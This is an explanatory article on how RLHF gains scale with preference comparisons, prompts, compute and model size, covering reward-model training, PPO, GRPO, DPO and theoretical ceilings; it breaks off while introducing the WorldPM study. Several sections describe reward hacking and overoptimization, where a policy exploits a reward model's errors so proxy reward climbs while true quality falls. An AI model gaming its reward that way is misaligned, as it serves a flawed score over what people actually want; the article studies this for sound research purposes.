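# Returns to preference data, prompts and compute in RLHF across model sizes

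## What is being increased in preference training, and what counts as a return?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks, such as summarising a long post, where nobody can write a rule for a good answer but most people can recognise the better of two.

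RLHF is one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned from a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also describes two other stages, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a unit test supplies the score. According to Lambert, RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and improves capabilities to a lesser extent.

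Preference training requires labels and computing time, and developers want to know how much better a model will get with more of either. In the initial training on text, larger models and more text bring fairly predictable improvements. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does RLHF Scale?* that the same question has been studied far less for RLHF. It is also harder to pose, because "more data" can refer to several different quantities and "better" to several different scores.

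### From SFT model to trained policy

After pretraining, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the result is the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reports using about 13,000 prompts for this step.

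The SFT model then writes two or more responses to each prompt in a set, and a human or machine labeller marks which is better. One prompt, two responses and a label make up a comparison, or preference pair.

The reward model learns from these comparisons. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

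$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

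$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model with parameters $\phi$, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over that set. A pair that the model orders correctly with a lead of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum. The same pair in the wrong order adds 2.13.

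The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing, and the choice of zero point is a convention. The InstructGPT team set it at the average reward of the human-written demonstrations, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set it at the average reward of the untrained policy. A reward of 1.5 therefore means little unless the reader knows the zero point and the scale.

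The last step trains the policy, the language model that developers want to improve. It begins as a copy of the SFT model, writes responses to a stream of training prompts, and receives a reward for each from the reward model. Its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{P}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

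In this expression $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of training prompts, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. The distance itself is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

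The divergence between the policy and the SFT model is zero when the two behave identically. If every response the policy writes is twice as probable as it was under the SFT model, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be right.

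Most of the studies that follow use one of two algorithms to optimize the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, the policy samples new responses, and training raises the probability of those whose reward is higher than a learned value function predicted. PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that training can make several passes over the same batch without changing the policy too much.

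*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty directly into the loss.

A reward model can also improve answers without policy training. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model generates N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. This too shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence that Gao and colleagues compute as $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The divergence is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 3.2 nats for N = 64, so sampling sixteen times as many responses increases the divergence about fivefold.

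### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the KL-penalized objective has a known best policy for any reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

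$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The troublesome term is identical in both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy in place of the ideal one, produces the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

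The other symbols keep their earlier meanings, and $h_\theta$ is a log ratio multiplied by $\beta$. It acts as an implicit reward, which is high when the policy is more likely than the SFT model to write the response. The two models are the same at the start, so every ratio is one and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs where the rejected response still has the higher implicit reward.

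DPO in this form is offline and trains on a fixed set of responses, while PPO and GRPO are online and train on new responses from the current policy. A DPO run has no separate reward model to enlarge and no unlabelled training prompts, so a developer can expand its data only by adding more comparisons.

### What "more data" can mean

Consider an invented project with a modest budget. Its developers collect preferences, train a reward model and then run GRPO.

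| Input | Amount in the invented project |
|---|---|
| Distinct prompts in the preference set | 2,000 |
| Comparisons | 12,000 (four responses to each prompt, all six pairs labelled) |
| Passes over the comparisons | 1 |
| Reward-model size | 4 billion parameters |
| Policy size | 8 billion parameters |
| Training prompts | 5,000, without labels |
| Responses per prompt in policy training | 8 |
| Policy training steps | 60 (250 prompts each, so three passes over the training prompts) |

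The policy writes 120,000 responses during this run. If the developers later report that they "doubled the data", they may have labelled six pairs for each of 2,000 new prompts, or six more pairs for each old prompt. Either would bring the total to 24,000 comparisons. They may instead have added another 5,000 training prompts without labelling any more pairs.

Published data sets differ widely on these counts. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) built 300,000 comparisons from only 1,000 prompts by sampling 600 responses to each prompt and splitting them into 300 pairs. That is more pairs than in UltraFeedback (61,135) or Dolci-Instruct-DPO (259,922), two open preference sets whose sizes are listed in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). The pair count alone doesn't show how few prompts the comparisons came from.

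Pairs that share a prompt also contain overlapping information. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs in one batch prevented the overfitting.

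Training prompts are much cheaper than comparisons because they need no labels. For its reinforcement-learning stage, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. An existing open reward model scores the policy's new responses to them. A team using this method could double its training prompts without paying for new comparisons.

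Responses per prompt and repeated passes are easy to confuse because both multiply the number of responses. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 responses to each question, all from the same version of the policy, with a pool of about 144,000 questions. The InstructGPT policies generated 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or about eight per prompt. They generated one response each time a prompt was used, over 500 batches, so later responses to the same prompt came from a policy that had already changed.

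Repetition means something different again for a reward model or for DPO, where a second pass shows the model exactly the same text. Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model for four passes over one set of comparisons led to no better a final policy than one pass, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons led to a substantially better one.

The last two quantities that can be increased are the sizes of the policy and the reward model. Both also affect how much compute each training step uses. Developers often change them together, which hides the effect of each. InstructGPT avoided this by using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

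### Marginal return

The marginal return on an input is the improvement from adding one more unit of it, or from doubling it, with the other inputs held fixed. If $Q(n)$ is the quality of the trained policy when the input has size $n$, the return on a doubling is $Q(2n) - Q(n)$.

Returns can look steady when counted per doubling of the data but shrinking when counted per comparison. Suppose the invented project gains 3 points on some benchmark with 12,000 comparisons, 4 points with 24,000 and 5 points with 48,000. Each doubling adds one point. But the first extra point took 12,000 more comparisons and the next took 24,000, so the return per comparison halved. Any quantity that grows with the logarithm of its input behaves like this. Both descriptions are correct, but the return per comparison matters more to whoever pays the labellers.

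Holding the other inputs fixed is difficult. For example, sampling more responses per prompt also adds training steps if the batch size is fixed. Hou and colleagues kept the number of steps the same by enlarging the batch in proportion to the number of responses, but the computing cost still rose. Their experiment therefore measures the return on extra responses at a fixed number of training steps, but doesn't show whether those responses were the best use of the money.

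### Which score has improved?

Training maximizes a proxy reward, which stands in for what people want and contains whatever errors the reward model has. To check it, researchers use a gold reward, a separate score that they trust more. Human judges can supply the gold reward, at some expense. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models and later scored the resulting policies. Aouad and colleagues did the same with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Such experiments are cheap to repeat, but their gold reward reflects human opinion only as well as the large model does.

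Benchmarks, such as sets of mathematics problems with known answers, are a further kind of check. Here is how the 60-step run of the invented project might look on all of these measures, with both rewards set to zero for the SFT model:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Benchmark score (%) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 0.9 | 52.4 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 53.0 | 0.8 |
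| 45 | 1.9 | 53.1 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 2.2 | 53.0 | 0.4 |

Over the second half of the run, the proxy reward rises by 0.7, the benchmark score does not move, and the gold reward loses half its gain. Someone who saw only the proxy column would keep training. Judging by the benchmark column, the last 30 steps seem useless but harmless, while judging by the gold column, they seem harmful. Researchers call this stage, where proxy reward still climbs while gold reward falls, overoptimization. They call it reward hacking when it happens because the policy exploits errors in the scorer.

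The numbers are invented, but real studies have found similar patterns. Hou and colleagues saw rewards rise steadily while scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks leveled off early. Stiennon and colleagues optimized a summarization policy so heavily against their reward model that the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

A flat benchmark score is weaker evidence than a falling gold reward. If preference training mostly affects style, as Lambert holds, scores on a mathematics test can stay flat while readers increasingly prefer the answers. Scoring answers to new prompts with the same reward model shows whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar questions, but those scores are still subject to the reward model's errors.

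The gain from preference training is the trained policy's score minus the SFT model's score on the same test, and it may account for very little of a high final score. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, the SFT model averaged 50.7 across five benchmarks and the best policy in their comparison of PPO with GRPO reached 53.9, so about 94% of the final score was there before reinforcement learning began. A larger policy can easily finish ahead of a smaller one despite gaining less, because it started with a higher score.

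The significance of a gain in points also depends on the starting score. Going from 90% to 92% removes 20% of the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 52% removes 4%. A developer choosing which model to release can reasonably look at the final score alone, but one deciding whether to pay for another 12,000 comparisons needs to know both the gain and the SFT score it started from.

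## How does the attainable gain grow with the number of comparisons?

Ideally, developers would have a formula that predicts the gain from the number of comparisons. By 2022, researchers had a formula for how a policy's gold reward changes as optimization moves the policy away from its starting point. A formula that includes the number of comparisons came only in 2026, and the experiments behind it chose among sampled responses without training a policy.

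### Gold reward and distance from the starting policy

Gao and colleagues labeled every comparison with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-N sampling.

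They expressed the distance between the optimized policy and the starting one as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. With the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

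The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and on the proxy. This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. To illustrate with made-up values, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gold reward is 1.25 at the peak, and the whole gain is lost by $d = 5$. Halving $\beta$ would double both the peak gold reward and the $d$ at which it occurs.

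Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), then ran a new experiment with 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula still fitted, which is stronger evidence for it than its fit to the original data. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. A curve of the same shape also fits the win rates of policies trained by DPO and related methods, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

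KL distances are comparable only within one method, because PPO moves the policy much further than best-of-N does for the same improvement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models. Its largest best-of-N run used 12,500 samples and reached 8.4 nats, while its plots of PPO runs extend to 150 nats.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on held-out pairs, and reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons averaged 0.686. With 8,000 comparisons, the loss fell to 0.655. Beyond about 2,000, more comparisons brought higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Larger reward models generally improved faster, but they needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to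 do noticeably better than guessing.

When the team changed the size of the reward model, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed approximately logarithmic trends, from which they could predict the peak for other sizes. They could not find such a rule for data size, where the trends were, in their words, "not as cleanly described".

Coste and colleagues also found, under more realistic conditions, that the final gold reward rose as they added comparisons. They flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels because human annotators typically agree with each other on only 60 to 75% of pairs.

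### Why gold reward falls while proxy reward rises

One riddle from the experiments of Gao and colleagues shows overoptimization on a small scale: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When their 12-million-parameter proxy picked the best of 10 answers, it picked "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy reward was now 0.90 and the gold reward −0.34. A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer, but it is also more likely to contain an answer that the proxy badly overrates. (Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many.)

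*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

Random error alone, though, need not make gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy reward $\hat{x}$, the average gold reward is then

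$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=\hat{x}] = \hat{x}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, gold reward rises by half of any increase in proxy reward. If extra comparisons cut the variance of the noise to a quarter, gold reward rises by 80% of any increase.

A decline requires the reward model's errors to get worse among the responses it scores highest. Gao and colleagues think this happens because optimization produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model might learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to such failures, and the shortfall in $\alpha$ to ordinary noise.

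The faulty region can be small. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy that matched the true reward except among its top-scoring responses, where higher proxy reward meant lower true reward. As the number of samples grew, true reward rose and then fell, because the selected response was more likely to come from the faulty region. If the proxy is unreliable on its top-scoring 5% of responses, a single sample falls in that group 5% of the time, the best of 14 does about half the time, and the best of 50 does 92% of the time.

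In policy training, a weaker KL penalty has a similar effect. The formula for the best policy, on which DPO is based, contains the factor exp(reward / penalty weight). A response that the proxy overrates by 1 point therefore becomes 2.7 times too likely (before normalization) when the weight is 1, and 148 times too likely when it is 0.2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact formula for the resulting loss of gold reward, which contains this exponential factor.

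A KL limit gives less protection when very large errors in the proxy reward are more common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous ones are relatively common, some policies can reach any proxy reward while being no better than the starting model. These policies put a little probability on responses with huge errors, which barely changes the KL divergence. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, so this looks more like a risk for future reward sources than a problem with present ones.

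Collecting comparisons in rounds should also help, because each new reward model is trained on the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues calculate, but did not test, that $k$ rounds raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$ compared with a single round over the same total distance $d$, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and distances are additive across rounds.

### A ceiling for any use of M comparisons

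Aouad and colleagues ask how much gain a set of comparisons could support if used as well as possible, rather than how a particular reward model behaves. They find that this gain is of order $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed between the new policy and the old one.

Their model is a simple selection problem. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$, so $p$ crudely measures how much comparisons collected on some prompts help with others. The base policy picks answers independently of their rewards, so its average gold reward is $\mu$. The new policy picks answers using the labels on $M$ pairs, which are chosen in advance without knowledge of the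 rewards. Its gain $\Delta$ is its average gold reward minus $\mu$.

The size of the gain depends on how quickly the tail of a normal distribution shrinks. The chance that a draw lies more than $x$ standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$. The best of $m$ draws sits near the level that one draw in $m$ exceeds, so $e^{-x^2/2} \approx 1/m$ and $x \approx \sqrt{2\log m}$. This estimate is somewhat too high for small $m$, but it grows at about the right rate. The best of 10 draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.51, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

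The theorem gives an upper bound:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

It combines two separate limits, one from the divergence and one from the comparisons.

For the divergence limit, consider the base policy first. It chooses without regard to reward, so the reward of its answer is just one draw from the normal distribution. For any positive number $t$, this implies

$$\mathbb{E}_{0}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

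where $R$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under the base policy. A standard inequality then limits how much an average can change between two distributions. For any function $f$, the average of $f$ under a distribution $P$ is at most $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Let $P$ describe the new policy's choices, let $Q$ describe the base policy's, and take $f = t(R-\mu)$. The divergence is at most $K$, so

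$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every positive $t$, and the bound is tightest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. Both terms on the right-hand side then equal $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$, and their sum is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

With a divergence of $K$ nats, a policy can do about as well as picking the best of $e^K$ responses. The limit applies even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved the square-root limit for any reward whose tails are no fatter than a normal distribution's, and pointed out that no algorithm can exceed it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the best policy reaches the limit when rewards are exactly normal. This explains the first part of the 2022 curves, where gold reward rises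 roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$.

The second limit begins with a count. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, whose expected reward remains $\mu$. The policy can therefore do no better than to pick the best response that is both suitable for the prompt and present in some comparison. On average there are at most $2pM$ of these. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of them exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, which gives

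$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\exp\!\left(\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}\right)$$

The exponential on the right is at least 1, so the whole right-hand side is at most $1+2pM$ times that exponential. By Jensen's inequality, $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$,

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This has the same form as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ replacing $K$, so minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both limits hold, so the gain can't exceed the smaller one.

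Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get fairly close to the ceiling. They pick about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once, which reveals the full ranking. With 5,000 comparisons, they could rank 100 responses. Given a prompt, the policy randomly draws up to $e^K$ of the suitable ranked responses and returns the best. For large $M$ and $K$, its gain approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. The square root inside the logarithm halves the $\log M$ term, so for a fixed $p$ and a $K$ large enough not to limit the gain, the policy falls short of the ceiling by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$.

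Noisy labels don't change the upper bound. They weaken the guarantee for small datasets, but ranking responses by their share of wins still works because the errors average out with more ranked responses.

### How far to optimize, and what more labels can add

Ignoring the constants inside the logarithm, the part of the ceiling that depends on data is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$:

| Comparisons | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Increase over the previous row |
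|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.63 | |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 10% |

For the hypothetical project, doubling the comparisons from 12,000 to 24,000 would raise the attainable gain by 3.6%. Doubling the gain attainable with 10,000 comparisons would require $10^{16}$ comparisons.

These percentages depend on the neglected constants. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the full formula gives increases of 20% and 14% from a lower base for the last two steps, instead of 12% and 10%. Returns still diminish, but early labels look more valuable when comparisons transfer poorly between prompts.

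The theorem also relates the amount of optimization to the amount of data. If $K$ is well below $\log(pM)$, some of the gain goes unused. Raising $K$ well above that level brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the formula is of little use for setting $K$ from scratch, but it does suggest how to adjust a value that already works. With ten times as many comparisons, $K$ can rise by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-N sampling means ten times as many samples.

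The rule is harder to transfer to PPO, which incurs much more KL divergence for the same gain. Even for best-of-N, the usual formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$ is only an upper bound on the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an extreme example with two equally likely responses, where the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats but the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

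In the theorem, the ceiling on gold reward flattens when $K$ is too large, but nothing makes gold reward fall, because the ideal proxy in the proof assigns every response its expected reward given the labels. A response that nobody compared gets the average score $\mu$, so optimizing harder can't lead the policy to a response that only looks good. Trained reward models instead give confident scores to unfamiliar responses, and gold reward declines as a result.

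Real reward models therefore have room to improve without any new labels. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and scored each response conservatively, for example by the lowest of its five rewards. With best-of-12,500 sampling, this raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels flipped. Some of this gain comes from avoiding damage that stopping earlier would also have prevented. Still, the gain is much larger than the 12% by which ten times the labels raises the ceiling.

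### Testing the square-root-logarithm rule

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses sampled for each prompt. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward.

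They then fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to the gold reward at ten dataset sizes, with four choices of $f$. The table gives the $R^2$ of each fit, the share of the variation in gold reward that the curve accounts for. "Tilting" means weighting the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, which approximates the policy that ideal KL-penalized training would produce.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
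|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

For the noisy runs, the team drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model. As a result, 33.6% of labels differed from the noiseless ones, which is close to the rate at which human annotators disagree. The fits were looser, but the curves kept the same shape. The team did not run the 4-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels.

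The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, the two fit about equally well, and $\log M$ fits slightly better when labels are noisy. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, significance tests favour $\sqrt{\log M}$.

The two forms are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ departs from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of its total rise. If two curves that match at those end points were extended to 300 million comparisons, the logarithmic one would predict only about 30% more gain beyond 300,000 than the square-root one. For someone buying labels, both curves mean that an additional comparison adds roughly a tenth as much once the dataset is ten times larger.

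A more serious limitation is that the number of prompts and the number of training steps both grew with $M$. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve could just as well describe returns to prompts, so it can't be used to predict what happens when a developer labels more pairs for the same prompts. With batches of 600 comparisons and a single pass, the reward model took one gradient step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same comparisons did not help, which suggests that steps alone don't explain the curve, but Aouad and colleagues did not separate the effect of steps from that of data.

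The experiment also paired responses differently from the proof, which compares every chosen response with every other. In the experiment, each response appeared in exactly one pair. This matters because the number of comparisons needed to learn a reward depends on how much the compared responses differ in quality and how well the pairs connect the responses to one another, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains. A good fit is therefore evidence for the shape of the curve more than for the mechanism in the theorem.

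Gold rewards in the experiment were not quite normally distributed either. For all four prompts the team examined, they had a longer tail on the low side. The rule still fitted, which suggests that it doesn't depend closely on normality.

The limit of 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, may have lowered the results for the largest datasets. In the theorem, the comparisons remain the tighter limit at $M = 300{,}000$ only if $p$ is below about 0.5%. Choosing the best N for each proxy also required the gold model. A developer without one would have to find the best N by human evaluation or accept a lower gain.

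Gold models also don't capture everything that can go wrong. Gao and colleagues warn that this kind of experiment gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and probably underestimates it more when the proxy is nearly as large as the gold model. The gap between 4 and 70 billion parameters helps here, but both are language models and may share mistakes that no human labeller would make.

All of these gains came from selecting or reweighting responses that an existing model had written. On a summarization task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared selection with training and measured both against the largest reward possible at each KL divergence. Best-of-N came close to that maximum throughout, though it needed nearly 10,000 samples per prompt at the highest divergences. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search over training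 settings. A trained policy would therefore probably gain less from a given set of comparisons than the curves of Aouad and colleagues indicate, and its gain might also grow at a different rate.

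## Do more preference labels make a better reward model in practice?

Aouad and colleagues used a single large model to label every pair in their experiments, so all the labels followed one standard. Real datasets combine labels from thousands of people and, increasingly, from language models, and their labels often conflict. Adding more such data sometimes improves a reward model a great deal and sometimes does nothing. The gain depends mostly on how many of the labels are right and on what the test measures.

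Most studies report accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Random guessing would score 50%. The test pairs may come from the same source as the training data or from a public benchmark such as RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

### Gains from doubling a dataset

The commonly quoted figure of a 1.1% rise in accuracy with each doubling of the comparisons is not a general rule. Stiennon and colleagues estimated it for one summarization dataset, up to about 65,000 comparisons. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) gives a larger figure, 2.4 to 4.7%, but it also applies to only one dataset, SafeRLHF, which had the largest gains of the four tested.

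Shen and colleagues trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, though by less for the larger models. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. In one comparison, training on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF worked better than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

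Some of the datasets were also highly redundant. Between 10 and 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of the accuracy achieved with the full dataset, whereas SafeRLHF needed at least half. These percentages understate the value of the remaining data, because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. For example, if the full dataset gives 70%, then 95% of that is 66.5%, so the remaining pairs add 3.5 of the 20 points gained over guessing.

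### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoided the cost of labelling by using votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each of their 15 million pairs contains two answers to the same question, and the answer with more net votes counts as preferred. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs in a single pass.

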